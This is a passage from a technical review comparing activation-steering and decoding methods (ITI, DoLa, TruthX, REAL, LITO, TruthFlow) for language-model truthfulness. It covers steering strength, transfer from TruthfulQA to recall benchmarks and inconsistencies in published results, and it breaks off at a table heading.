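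*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) gives a mathematical account of why steering works best at a moderate strength. It analyses a simplified language model steered by a difference of means. As the steering strength α increases, the probability of the target concept rises along an S-shaped curve and levels off. For small α, cross-entropy grows in proportion to α², so doubling the strength quadruples the increase. A benefit that levels off and a harm that accelerates would together make performance rise and then fall as α increases.

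They also work out what happens in a real transformer when the steering strength is very high. Before predicting a token, the model rescales its running vector to a standard size. When the added vector is far larger than everything else, the rescaling shrinks the rest to almost nothing, and the prediction no longer depends on the prompt. Their tests on eleven language models showed the initial rise in cross-entropy and a plateau at very high strengths. They steered the running vector itself towards concepts such as joy and evil, so the results don't give a best strength for ITI. But ITI's shifts end up in the same running vector, so the same limit should apply.

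Multiple-choice scores are a poor way to choose the steering strength because the model writes no answer and so can't decline to give one. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) varied the strength and the number of heads on LLaMA2-7B-chat, using a method that steers only some inputs. As both increased, MC1, MC2 and the share of true answers kept improving, but informativeness fell.

A model that seldom says anything false has little to gain from ITI. *IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ITI on six newer chat models, and the combined score rose on four and fell on two. On Llama2 7B, true answers rose only from 93.7% to 95.7%, because the model was already declining over a third of the questions. Informative answers fell from 63.0% to 54.9%, and the combined score fell from 56.7% to 50.9%. Wang and colleagues blame refusals, but they also report that refusals fell from 36.5% to 30.6% of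 answers, so the additional uninformative answers must have been of some other kind, perhaps vague or off the point.

### One shift for every question

ITI applies the same vector for every question, without checking whether the model is about to repeat a myth or give a correct answer. One TruthfulQA question describes a federal state in the Gulf whose name begins with "United". LLaMA-7B correctly answered "The United Arab Emirates", but with ITI it answered that the country was the United States of America.

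Damage of this kind can outweigh the gains in a whole category. In IBM's run, ITI raised MC1 from 0.275 to 0.340 overall. The number of correct answers rose from 6 to 16 out of 22 on superstitions, but fell from 7 to 1 out of 15 on questions designed to confuse one place with another. Of the 817 questions IBM scored, 797 had also supplied the labels, so the overall gain may be too optimistic. The losses are stronger evidence of damage because they occurred even though labels from nearly all of these questions had helped to set the direction. Li and colleagues saw improvement in most categories, but they scored written answers, where an evasive answer about a place counts as true.

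Two later methods also rely on labelled answers but adapt the shift to the input. *Enhanced Language Model Truthfulness with Learnable Intervention and Uncertainty Expression* (2024) argues that a uniform strength is too weak for some questions and too strong for others. Its method generates answers at several strengths, then picks the most accurate or declines to answer. Wang and colleagues vary the direction instead. They sort each head's activations into clusters, compute several directions between clusters of false and true answers, and pick one to suit the current input. On Llama2 7B, this gave a combined score of 78.5%, against 50.9% for ITI.

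### Two ways to fail on another dataset

A user who takes ITI from TruthfulQA to TriviaQA reuses the same heads, direction and strength. The direction may be wrong for the new questions, because a difference of means captures whatever separates true from false answers in the labelled set, which may include more than truth. In TruthfulQA, many true answers deny something ("Nothing happens") and many false ones make a colourful claim. If part of the direction encodes denial or caution, that part won't help the model answer a trivia question where it must choose between two planets, such as Uranus and Neptune.

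Suppose the invented head's shift of (1.8, 2.4) is applied to quiz questions whose true and false answers differ only along the first dimension. Then the 1.8 is useful, and the 2.4 along the second dimension only disturbs the output. If the answers instead differ along (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to the shift, none of the shift is useful at any strength. In real heads, the direction separating true from false answers may well differ between subjects, since *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that most domain-specific directions steered Llama-8B better than a general one.

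A correct direction can also be applied at the wrong strength. Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that the strength at which a token's probability peaks varies with the prompt, and ITI's best strength can vary even on one benchmark. Li and colleagues found that 15 was best for LLaMA-7B in their first search and 20 in a later comparison that used more training questions. Wang and colleagues tried only 2, 4 and 6 for their six chat models.

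The best steering strength also depends on how often the model is right without steering. Suppose a given strength disturbs a fifth of all answers, right and wrong alike. If the model starts with 30 right answers out of 100, steering puts 6 of them at risk and can correct at most 14 wrong ones. If it starts with 80 right, steering puts 16 at risk and can correct at most 4. A strength that improves results on TruthfulQA, where LLaMA-7B is mostly wrong, may therefore be too high for an easier set of questions.

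A wrong strength is much easier to fix than a wrong direction. The user can try several values of α on a modest number of answered questions from the new dataset and keep the best, which requires labels only for tuning. If every value above zero lowers the score, the direction or the choice of heads is the more likely cause. Replacing either one requires answers from the new domain labelled true or false, and datasets like TriviaQA don't supply the false ones.

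## What the inventors' own tests show about transfer

Li and colleagues used TriviaQA and Natural Questions to test whether ITI works outside TruthfulQA. Both datasets supply only correct answers, so they had GPT-4 write false ones. Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa on several factual and reasoning benchmarks, but not on Natural Questions or TriviaQA. Later teams proposed steering methods meant to generalize better to new questions, and most also tested transfer.

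### ITI away from TruthfulQA

Li and colleagues tested LLaMA-7B on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and MMLU, using the same heads, directions and settings they had fixed on TruthfulQA. For Natural Questions and TriviaQA, they measured whether the model assigned a higher probability to the true answer than to GPT-4's "most plausible sounding but false" one, rather than having it write its own answers. For MMLU, they used the standard evaluation.

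| Benchmark | Guessing | LLaMA-7B | With ITI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, true against false answer | 50 | 46.6 | 51.3 | +4.7 |
| TriviaQA, true against false answer | 50 | 89.6 | 91.1 | +1.5 |
| MMLU | 25 | 35.7 | 40.2 | +4.5 |

All three scores went up, which is evidence that the TruthfulQA direction captures more than a tendency to reject myths. On the 3,610 Natural Questions items, the steered model made about 170 more correct choices, too many to attribute to chance.

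The design of the test makes transfer look easier than it is, though. Before steering, LLaMA-7B did slightly worse than guessing on Natural Questions, so it gave GPT-4's false answers a higher probability than the true ones more often than not. Those false answers were written to sound plausible, which makes them similar to the ones in TruthfulQA. A direction that makes a model less likely to choose plausible falsehoods should therefore improve its score here, even if it doesn't help the model produce the correct answer itself.

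For example, suppose LLaMA-7B is asked which planet Herschel discovered and gives "Saturn" a probability of 0.40, "Neptune" 0.20 and "Uranus" 0.15. The test compares the true answer, "Uranus", only with "Neptune", the false answer GPT-4 supplied. If ITI swaps those two probabilities, the model is scored correct, but it would still say "Saturn" if it wrote its own answer. A ranking test also can't detect that a model has started to decline questions.

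As a control on TruthfulQA, Li and colleagues steered along a random direction at strength 20, which raised the combined true-and-informative score only from 30.5 to 31.2. Disturbing the heads was therefore not enough to improve TruthfulQA scores. The same is probably true of Natural Questions and MMLU, but this is an assumption because they don't report the control for the other benchmarks.

### DoLa on four sizes of LLaMA

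Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa on LLaMA models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. The table gives each score without and with DoLa.

| Test | 7B | 13B | 33B | 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA MC1 | 25.6 → 32.2 | 28.3 → 28.9 | 31.7 → 30.5 | 30.8 → 31.1 |
| TruthfulQA MC2 | 40.6 → 63.8 | 43.3 → 64.9 | 49.5 → 62.3 | 46.9 → 64.6 |
| TruthfulQA MC3 | 19.2 → 32.1 | 20.8 → 34.8 | 24.2 → 34.0 | 22.7 → 34.3 |
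| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 26.9 → 40.8 | 32.4 → 44.6 | 31.7 → 49.1 | 34.8 → 49.2 |
| TruthfulQA, declined | 2.9 → 0.6 | 6.7 → 2.1 | 38.1 → 8.2 | 19.1 → 4.8 |
| FACTOR, news | 58.3 → 62.0 | 61.1 → 62.5 | 63.8 → 65.4 | 63.6 → 66.2 |
| FACTOR, Wikipedia | 58.6 → 62.2 | 62.6 → 66.2 | 69.5 → 70.3 | 72.2 → 72.4 |
| StrategyQA | 60.1 → 64.1 | 66.6 → 67.6 | 69.9 → 72.1 | 70.5 → 72.9 |
| GSM8K | 10.8 → 10.5 | 16.7 → 18.0 | 33.8 → 35.5 | 51.2 → 54.0 |

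The written answers are the most convincing result. DoLa raised their combined score by 12 to 17 points at every model size. Part of this gain comes from the models declining to answer less often, especially at 33B, where the share of true answers fell from 62.5% to 56.4%. But the answers the models did give were also more often true, assuming the judge counted every refusal as true. With refusals excluded, the share of true answers rose from 28% to 42% at 7B, from 34% to 48% at 13B, from 39% to 53% at 33B and from 38% to 52% at 65B, a gain of 13 or 14 points each time.

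With LLaMA-7B as the weaker model, contrastive decoding (CD) made LLaMA-33B decline 62.7% of the TruthfulQA questions. The share of true answers rose to 81.5%, but only 36.7% of answers were both true and informative. Chuang and colleagues suspect that the larger model follows the prompt's instruction about "I have no comment" better than the smaller one, and that subtracting the smaller model's prediction amplifies this difference.

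DoLa's gains are much smaller outside TruthfulQA, ranging from 0.2 to 4.0 points, with one loss of 0.3. The gain on the Wikipedia part of FACTOR almost disappears at 65B. Of these results, only the StrategyQA result tests transfer from another dataset (GSM8K), and DoLa gained 1.0 to 4.0 points there.

The pattern also appeared outside LLaMA. On MPT-7B, a base model from MosaicML, DoLa raised the combined TruthfulQA score from 26.6 to 46.0 but StrategyQA only from 59.5 to 60.3. Other teams later ran DoLa on Natural Questions and TriviaQA.

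### DoLa against ITI on LLaMA-7B

Chuang and colleagues also list ITI's results on LLaMA-7B. DoLa scores higher on MC1 (32.2 against 25.9) and slightly lower on the combined score (40.8 against 43.5). They describe DoLa as matching ITI, which needs labels.

The ITI row is almost certainly copied from an experiment by Li and colleagues. Its three figures, 25.9 for MC1, 49.1 for true answers and 43.5 for the combined score, are identical to theirs, and the row is blank wherever their experiment has no figure. They limited ITI to 5% of TruthfulQA, about 41 questions, because they were comparing it with placing examples in the prompt, which can't hold many more.

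The two teams also compute the combined score differently. Li and colleagues multiply the rate of true answers by the rate of informative ones. The DoLa figures are lower than that product and appear to be the share of answers that are both true and informative. At 33B, for example, multiplying would give the unmodified model 43.1 instead of 31.7. The table below uses the product throughout.

| LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA | True (%) | True × informative (%) | MC1 |
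|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified, tested by Chuang and colleagues | 30.4 | 29.3 | 25.6 |
| DoLa | 42.1 | 41.4 | 32.2 |
| Unmodified, tested by Li and colleagues | 31.6 | 30.5 | 25.7 |
| ITI, 5% of questions | 49.1 | 43.5 | 25.9 |
| Examples in the prompt, 5% of questions | 49.5 | 49.5 | 32.5 |
| ITI, two-fold validation, strength 20 | 45.1 | 42.3 | 28.8 |
| ITI, two-fold validation, separate run | 54.5 | 50.8 | – |

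DoLa raised the combined score for truth and informativeness by 12.1 points over its team's baseline, and ITI, fitted on 5% of the questions, raised it by nearly the same amount, 13.0 points over its own. ITI made more answers true, but judging from its reported figures, only about 89% of its answers were informative, compared with 98% for DoLa.

With more labels, the comparison with DoLa depends on which ITI result is used. Both two-fold runs used half of TruthfulQA at a time, but their combined scores differ by more than eight points. One is level with DoLa and the other is well ahead of it. Li and colleagues say that the random seed had little influence, so the gap is more likely due to different settings than to chance.

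With the same 5% of TruthfulQA, showing the model questions and answers in the prompt worked better than computing a direction from them. Adding ITI to the prompt raised the combined score only from 49.5 to 51.4. For someone who already has a few dozen labelled answers of the right kind, the prompt is the first thing to try. This experiment didn't test whether TruthfulQA examples in the prompt would help with trivia questions.

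### Why DoLa's MC2 scores barely vary

DoLa's MC2 scores are suspiciously uniform. The four models score between 40.6 and 49.5 without DoLa, but all score between 62.3 and 64.9 with it. The choice of early layer also makes little difference. Contrasting with layer 0 alone gives 61.1 to 63.6, and choosing among all even-numbered layers gives 61.5 to 63.9.

MC1 improved clearly only at 7B. At the larger sizes it changed by +0.6, −1.2 and +0.3 points, a difference of at most ten of the 817 questions. Chuang and colleagues regard MC1 as less stable than MC2 and MC3 because it counts only the top answer, while the other two use all the listed answers. That could explain the noise in MC1, but not why models of such different sizes end up with nearly the same MC2.

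One possible cause is how DoLa scores tokens that fail its plausibility threshold. When the model generates its own answer, it never picks these tokens. In a multiple-choice test, the reference answers are fixed and may contain several of them. A score of minus infinity would rule out the whole answer, so Chuang and colleagues give each one −1000 instead.

An answer's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. One token below the threshold puts the total near −1000 and two put it near −2000, while other tokens usually contribute a few points each. The ranking therefore depends almost entirely on how many tokens in each answer fall below the threshold, and the contrast between layers only breaks ties.

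Suppose a question has one true and one false answer, with these invented numbers:

| | True answer | False answer | True answer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log-probability | −9.0 | −8.5 | 0.38 |
| Discarded tokens | 1 | 2 | |
| Sum of the other tokens' log ratios | 4 | 9 | |
| DoLa's score | −996 | −1991 | 1.00 |

The true answer now has all the probability, even though the log ratios favour the false one. If the true answer had contained two discarded tokens and the false one only one, the true answer's share would have been zero. Averaged over many questions, MC2 then comes close to the share of questions on which some true answer ranks first. The 40.6 that LLaMA-7B gets with ordinary decoding is a different quantity, so the difference between the two scores doesn't measure an improvement in truthfulness.

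MC3 rose, so more true answers scored above all the false ones. A change of scale alone can't cause this, but a penalty for tokens discarded by the threshold can, so the improvement could come from the threshold, the contrast or both.

Two results suggest that the penalty isn't the whole explanation. First, LLaMA-7B's MC2 fell from 63.8 to 52.2 when the team kept DoLa's final softmax. The softmax changes the scores of the surviving tokens but leaves the penalty in place, since a token at −1000 still has a log-probability of about −1000 afterwards. A token can raise an answer's score only when the softmax is removed, in which case a long answer may gain from its length.

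The other result comes from GPT-2 Medium, where MC2 was almost unchanged, at 41.4 with DoLa and 41.9 without it. The penalty evidently doesn't raise MC2 for every model, but it could still exaggerate any existing difference between the probabilities a model assigns to true and false answers. If a small model assigns both about equally low probabilities, counting discarded tokens won't favour either.

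A useful control would apply the same threshold and the same −1000 penalty to the model's ordinary probabilities, without an early layer. If MC2 still rose to about 60, the contrast would explain little of the gain. Chuang and colleagues don't report this control, so the penalty remains a possible explanation. The written answers don't have this problem, which is another reason to trust them more than MC2.

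### Newer steering methods that use only TruthfulQA labels

A direction taken from TruthfulQA may encode the wording of its answers as well as their truth. Zhang, Yu and Feng (2024), in *TruthX*, tried to separate the two. They ran true and false answers through the model and recorded activations only at tokens that occurred in both. They then trained an autoencoder, a small network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, to split each activation into two parts:

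- The truthful part should be similar for all true answers and different for false ones.
- The semantic part should stay the same for a given token, whether the answer containing it is true or false.

TruthX computes a difference of means, as ITI does, but within the truthful part. To steer, it reconstructs the current activation twice, once with the truthful part moved towards true answers and once with it moved towards false ones. The difference between the two reconstructions is the shift, so it varies with the input. TruthX applies it to ten of the model's attention and feed-forward modules. (Feed-forward modules are the other main component of each layer and process each token separately.)

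On TruthfulQA, TruthX raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's MC1 from 34.6 to 54.2. The wording of the answers mattered, since MC1 reached only 41.6 when the team used all tokens instead of just the shared ones. The team then applied the trained method to other benchmarks without new labels. As in the ITI paper, the model only ranked answers.

| Llama-2-7B-Chat, labels from TruthfulQA only | Unmodified | ITI | TruthX |
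|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 54.90 | 57.83 | 59.60 |
| TriviaQA | 66.75 | 65.95 | 66.79 |
| FACTOR, news | 64.67 | 53.28 | 65.83 |
| FACTOR, expert | 64.83 | 51.69 | 65.25 |
| FACTOR, Wikipedia | 56.95 | 43.82 | 57.18 |

TruthX gained almost 20 points on TruthfulQA, but only 4.7 on Natural Questions and almost none on TriviaQA. Its main advantage over ITI is that it harms performance less. ITI also helped on Natural Questions, but it lowered scores by 11 to 13 points on FACTOR, where the model has to judge the continuation of a passage instead of a short answer.

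The fall from 58.55 to 43.82 given earlier for ITI on the Wikipedia part of FACTOR probably compares two different models. *Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucination with Faithful Finetuning* lists 34.64 and 43.82 as ITI's scores on LLaMA-7B, but these match Zhang and colleagues' ITI scores on Llama-2-7B-Chat to the second decimal. On Llama-2-7B-Chat alone, the score fell from 56.95 to 43.82, which is still a large drop.

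A trained TruthX can also work on a closely related model. The version trained on Llama-2-7B raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's MC1 score by 11 points, while the one trained on Baichuan2-7B-Chat, from an unrelated family, lowered it by 28 points. Anyone who downloads a direction should therefore check which model it came from, even if the vectors have the right length.

In *REAL*, Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025) kept ITI's difference of means but changed how the heads are chosen. They suspect that a linear probe often picks the wrong heads because each head's output mixes many features. REAL compresses each head's output into a short sequence of discrete codes, then trains one small model on the sequences from true answers and another on those from false answers. A head scores well if comparing the two models' predictions reliably separates true answers from false ones. REAL steers the 48 highest-scoring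 heads, and it steers more strongly at those with higher scores.

The inventors reused the heads chosen on TruthfulQA, without further tuning, on MQuAKE, whose questions require several facts in sequence, and on CLUTRR, which asks about family relationships in short stories. On both, they report better exact match than with no steering or with ITI. This is a more demanding transfer test than ranking two answers, because the model has to produce the answer. But CLUTRR tests reasoning about a supplied story more than recall, so success there is weak evidence of transfer to closed-book trivia.

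REAL was also tested on NQSwap, a version of Natural Questions in which the document supplied with each question contradicts what the model has learned. The aim is to steer the model towards either its memory or the document. On Llama3-8B, REAL raised exact match for answers from memory from 26.6 to 49.3. However, it was trained on 3,038 examples from NQSwap itself, and it learned to tell whether an answer came from memory or from the document. The result is evidence that labels from the target dataset can be used to steer a model, but not that a truth direction transfers.

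### Labels from the target dataset

LITO is the method from *Enhanced Language Model Truthfulness with Learnable Intervention and Uncertainty Expression* that tries several steering strengths on each question. For some Natural Questions, such as which flag is red and has a gold star, no strength the team tried got Llama2-Chat-7B to answer correctly, so the method can also decline. It works in three steps:

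1. It uses ITI to generate five answers, at strengths 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25.
2. A small classifier reads the model's final-layer activations for all five and predicts which answers are correct.
3. LITO returns the answer the model is most confident in among those predicted to be correct. If there are none, it replies "I have no comment".

Unlike TruthX, LITO takes its labels from the benchmark it is tested on. The team used 1,000 questions each from Natural Questions and TriviaQA to compute ITI's directions, with false answers written by GPT-4, and another 3,000 to train the classifier. The model then wrote its own answers to the test questions.

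The main score is the geometric mean of accuracy and truthfulness, where truthfulness counts every refusal as truthful:

TA = √(truthfulness × accuracy)

The ITI column below shows the best of the five strengths, chosen after seeing the test results.

| TA score, labels from the tested dataset | Unmodified | ITI, best strength | LITO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, Llama2-Chat-7B | 29.2 | 31.7 | 38.8 |
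| Natural Questions, Llama2-Chat-13B | 32.7 | 33.9 | 41.5 |
| Natural Questions, Vicuna-7B | 30.0 | 30.3 | 36.2 |
| TriviaQA, Llama2-Chat-7B | 70.0 | 70.7 | 74.0 |
| TriviaQA, Llama2-Chat-13B | 76.1 | 76.2 | 76.6 |
| TriviaQA, Vicuna-7B | 67.7 | 68.3 | 72.0 |

LITO's gains can come from models declining questions rather than getting more answers right. Suppose a model answers 30 of 100 questions correctly and never declines, so its TA score is 30. If it declines 40 of the 70 questions it would have got wrong, its truthfulness rises to 70 and its TA score to 46, with the same 30 correct answers. The team acknowledges that LITO gives up some accuracy for more truthfulness.

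Two comparisons suggest that choosing when to decline matters more than steering. On TriviaQA with Vicuna-7B, a rule with no trained classifier scored 72.5, slightly above LITO's 72.0. The rule declines whenever the model's confidence in its best answer is below 0.6. The team also combined LITO with representation engineering, which instead finds directions by looking for the main axis of difference between paired true and untrue prompts. On Natural Questions with Llama2-Chat-7B, representation engineering alone raised the TA score only from 29.2 to 29.4, even at the best steering strength. Adding LITO's selection raised it to 35.5.

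The ITI column is better evidence of what labels can do for written answers. Its directions came from the matching dataset, and the team picked the strength after seeing the results. Even so, ITI gained at most 2.5 points on Natural Questions and 0.7 on TriviaQA with these three chat models. A mismatched dataset can't explain these small gains. More likely, either the models lacked the remaining answers or a constant shift couldn't elicit them.

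The LITO team also trained the method on one benchmark and tested it on another. Training on TruthfulQA transferred poorly, while training on TriviaQA often worked nearly as well as training on the target dataset. They suggest that TriviaQA's broad coverage helps. The amount of data may also matter, since they had only 408 TruthfulQA questions for both ITI and the classifier, compared with 4,000 for TriviaQA. A fair comparison of the two as sources of labels would use the same number of questions from each.

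### General knowledge and stronger steering

ITI raised LLaMA-7B's score on MMLU, which may be a sign that steering preserves general knowledge, but the same intervention made the model worse at predicting ordinary web text. In the experiment with 5% of TruthfulQA, cross-entropy rose from 2.16 to 2.48, so the model gave the correct next token about 27% less probability on average. On Vicuna, it rose from 2.63 to 3.36, which roughly halves that probability. Li and colleagues report MMLU only for LLaMA-7B and at one strength, so we can't tell at what point stronger steering would start to lower the score.

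Steering too strongly can reverse the gain even on TruthfulQA. When Zhan and colleagues varied ITI's strength on Llama2-7B-Chat, MC1 peaked at 35.2 at strength 10 and fell to 26.1 at strength 20, below the 28.5 they measured without steering. With the heads chosen by REAL, MC1 peaked at 42.8 at strength 20. Steering better-chosen heads can apparently be stronger before MC1 falls, at least on the questions that supplied the labels.

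ITI adds the same vector even when an activation already lies where true answers tend to be. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, adjust the shift to the distance that remains:

shift = (target − v · z) K v

Here z is the current activation, v is a unit vector along the difference of means, and v · z measures how far the activation lies along that direction. If the target is 3, the remaining distance is 2 when v · z is 1 and 0.1 when v · z is 2.9.

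The matrix K comes from a standard technique in control engineering that balances getting close to the target against keeping the shifts small. The technique also accounts for how a shift at one layer affects later ones, using a linear approximation of each layer. Skifstad and colleagues report better control of truthfulness than earlier steering methods, and they argue that large, uncoordinated shifts are one reason steering degrades a model.

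Their method should reduce unnecessary changes to the model's behavior, but even a small shift can turn a correct answer into a wrong one if it is in the wrong direction. Users therefore need to compare any gain in truthfulness with MMLU accuracy at the same steering strength. They would also have to decide how many correct MMLU answers they would give up for each point gained on TruthfulQA, which depends on what the model is for.

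### Why the inventors' results don't settle the comparison

Inventors have more reason to tune their own method than the methods they compare it with. Zhan and colleagues report that REAL beats ITI by 81.5% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with an MC1 score of 44.4 against 24.5. Without steering, the model scored 40.2, so most of the gap comes from ITI lowering the model's score, and REAL's own gain is 4.2 points. They suspect that ITI fails here because attention heads in this model share some of their components. That may be right, but ITI's original steering strength and number of heads were also chosen for a different model, LLaMA-7B.

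Zhang and colleagues, who developed TruthX, report that it raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's MC1 score by 19.6 points, to 54.2. Zhan and colleagues, who have a competing method, report a gain of only 3.0 points for the same model, to 31.5. The two papers may have used different prompts, splits or settings. Someone deciding whether to use TruthX can't tell from these results which gain to expect. Later teams have also had trouble reproducing gains from other methods.

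Some comparisons mix models. The main TruthfulQA table in *TruthX* uses Llama-2-7B-Chat as the baseline, but its DoLa scores match the ones Chuang and colleagues published for LLaMA-7B, and its CD scores match theirs for LLaMA-13B. DoLa raised MC1 by 6.6 points on LLaMA-7B, which is apparently where the table's DoLa score of 32.2 comes from. Next to the Llama-2-7B-Chat baseline of 34.6, that score makes DoLa look harmful.

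Judge models differ just as much. Zhang and colleagues, using fine-tuned GPT-3 judges, rated 86.3% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's unsteered answers as informative. Zhan and colleagues, using gpt-5-mini, rated only 5.3% as informative. That gap is larger than any plausible effect of steering, so combined scores from the two papers can't be ranked together.

None of these papers includes the test that would help most in choosing between DoLa and ITI. In that test, the same model would write closed-book answers to Natural Questions and TriviaQA from the same prompt, once with DoLa and once with ITI using a direction taken from TruthfulQA. Li et al. and Zhang et al. only had the model rank answers, and the LITO team didn't include DoLa. Exact match would be the right score because it counts a refusal as a wrong answer.

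## Side-by-side tests on Natural Questions and TriviaQA

Two 2024 papers each tested DoLa and ITI on the same chat models, which wrote closed-book answers to Natural Questions and TriviaQA. In both papers, DoLa changed the Llama models' scores little, but the results for ITI differed. Chen and colleagues found small gains from ITI on a 7B Llama 2 model, while Gema and colleagues found losses of 7 and 8 points on an 8B Llama 3 model. ITI also did harm in a 2025 test on the same Llama 3 model.

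### ITI on Llama 3 in 2025

*TruthFlow* (2025) introduces a steering method that uses a separate shift for each question instead of ITI's fixed shift. A small network predicts the shift from the model's activations at the end of the question. The method then keeps only the part of that shift along the main directions separating true from false answers in the training data.

The team took all its labels from TruthfulQA and had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write answers to 3,610 questions each from Natural Questions and TriviaQA, and to 10,000 from HaluEval, which pairs each right answer with a false one generated by ChatGPT. GPT-4 rated the answers, and the combined score is the share that were true multiplied by the share that were informative.

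| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Normal decoding | ITI | TruthFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, true × informative | 47.97 | 49.32 | 61.15 |
| Natural Questions, true | 57.78 | 49.22 | 58.01 |
| Natural Questions, true × informative | 50.36 | 38.07 | 51.21 |
| TriviaQA, true | 64.02 | 58.56 | 64.90 |
| TriviaQA, true × informative | 55.43 | 46.85 | 56.49 |
| HaluEval, true | 36.74 | 25.76 | 36.82 |
| HaluEval, true × informative | 33.86 | 16.13 | 33.87 |

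ITI gained 1.4 points on TruthfulQA and lost 9 to 18 on the other sets. The share of true answers on those sets fell by 5 to 11 points. Refusals count as true, so the steered model must have made more false statements, and extra refusals can't explain the whole loss. Its informativeness, calculated by dividing the combined scores by the truth scores, also fell from about 87% to 77% on Natural Questions and from 92% to 63% on HaluEval.

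TruthFlow did not hurt performance, but hardly any of its 13-point gain on TruthfulQA carried over. On Natural Questions it raised the share of true answers by 0.23 points, or about eight questions out of 3,610. The team describes the improvements on these datasets as significant, which seems overstated.

DoLa is missing from that table because the team tested it only on TruthfulQA, where they ran both DoLa and ITI on six chat models. They computed ITI's directions on half of the questions and tested on the other 409. DoLa raised the combined score on four models and lowered it on two, with changes between −2.0 and +2.9 points. ITI raised it on two and lowered it on four, with changes between −5.7 and +3.1 points. Two or three points is about ten of the 409 questions, so most of these changes could be due to chance. DoLa's MC1 fell by 2 to 11 points on all six models, even on those where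 its written answers improved.

These small effects on written answers are consistent with two other papers. *Steering off Course* (2025) found few significant gains from DoLa beyond the first LLaMA models. In *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), DoLa and ITI both scored slightly below greedy decoding on TruthfulQA.

Other recent papers cover only part of the comparison. *DeLTa* (2025), which proposes another decoding method, tests DoLa on TriviaQA and Natural Questions but doesn't test ITI. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) runs both methods on Qwen3.5-9B, with ITI at strength 15 and probes trained on TruthfulQA, but it tests whether the model corrects false claims in routine requests. Zhan and colleagues report TruthfulQA scores for both DoLa and ITI, but their DoLa scores are identical to those Chen and colleagues published, so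 they aren't a separate measurement.

### The two 2024 comparisons

Chen and colleagues tested the three sizes of Llama-2-chat on TriviaQA, Natural Questions, and HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require combining several facts. They computed ITI's directions from TruthfulQA and tuned each method's settings separately on each benchmark, using two-fold validation.

Gema and colleagues tested two sizes of Llama-3-Instruct on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and a third recall set, PopQA. For ITI, they downloaded models that jujipotle had published on Hugging Face with the intervention already stored in the weights, and ran them like ordinary models instead of computing directions themselves. They don't state the steering strength.

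The table gives each model's scores under normal decoding, then the change in points with each method. The TruthfulQA column is the share of written answers that are both true and informative. Chen and colleagues label theirs as a product, but their numbers fit a count of such answers. The other columns are exact match. "Third set" means HotpotQA for Llama 2 and PopQA for Llama 3.

| Model and method | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | Third set |
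|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-2-7B-chat, normal** | 55.8 | 44.4 | 21.8 | 19.6 |
| ITI | −3.3 | +2.1 | +1.7 | +0.1 |
| DoLa | +2.7 | +0.8 | +0.9 | +0.8 |
| Activation Decoding | +3.3 | +2.0 | +1.2 | +1.4 |
| **Llama-2-13B-chat, normal** | 57.5 | 63.0 | 33.1 | 23.8 |
| ITI | +0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DoLa | +2.5 | +0.2 | +1.5 | +0.7 |
| Activation Decoding | +4.8 | +1.5 | +2.8 | +1.8 |
| **Llama-2-70B-chat, normal** | 47.1 | 73.3 | 40.7 | 30.2 |
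| ITI | 0.0 | +0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DoLa | +7.2 | +0.8 | +1.2 | +1.0 |
| Activation Decoding | +8.6 | +0.9 | +1.7 | +1.4 |
| **Llama-3-8B-Instruct, normal** | 44.6 | 56.6 | 29.0 | 26.6 |
| ITI | +21.6 | −8.2 | −7.0 | −11.0 |
| DoLa, lower layers | −0.9 | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| DoLa, upper layers | −1.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Activation Decoding | −0.7 | −1.7 | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| DeCoRe (entropy) | +8.5 | −0.2 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
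| **Llama-3-70B-Instruct, normal** | 66.5 | 74.8 | 40.1 | 40.6 |
| ITI | −9.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | −1.0 |
| CD, 8B as weaker model | +9.9 | −1.9 | −3.9 | −3.6 |
| DoLa, lower layers | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DoLa, upper layers | −19.1 | −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| Activation Decoding | −11.9 | −0.6 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| DeCoRe (entropy) | −17.4 | 0.0 | +0.4 | −0.1 |

ITI had opposite effects on the two smallest models in almost every column. It lowered Llama 2's scores on TruthfulQA, the source of its labels, and raised them on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. It raised Llama 3's scores on TruthfulQA a great deal but lowered them on all three recall sets. Llama 2's gain on Natural Questions was small, about 60 of 3,610 questions, but probably not due to chance.

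ITI's results for the larger Llama 2 models are weak evidence about its effects, and they don't show that it is safe on large models. At 70B, all seven TruthfulQA measures that Chen and colleagues report, from the refusal rate to MC3, are identical to one decimal place with and without ITI. A shift large enough to matter would have changed at least a few of the 817 answers. Either the tuned strength was too weak to have any effect, or the edit was never applied to the model.

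### DoLa on recall questions

DoLa raised Llama 2's exact match scores on the recall sets by 0.2 to 1.5 points, but some of this gain may come from changes in wording rather than more correct answers. Chen and colleagues also report F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the accepted one. On TriviaQA with the 70B model, DoLa raised F1 from 68.4 to 72.3 but exact match only from 73.3 to 74.1. A word-for-word match has an F1 of 1, so average F1 can be lower than exact match only if the evaluation also counted longer answers containing the right string as matches. DoLa seems mostly to have trimmed surplus words from answers that were already right.

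With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, neither version of DoLa changed any recall score by more than 0.2 points. With Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, which Gema and colleagues tested without ITI, DoLa changed the recall scores by less than 0.1 points and left the true-and-informative score at 77.60.

Qwen2-7B-Instruct is the exception.

| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | Normal decoding | DoLa, lower layers | DoLa, upper layers |
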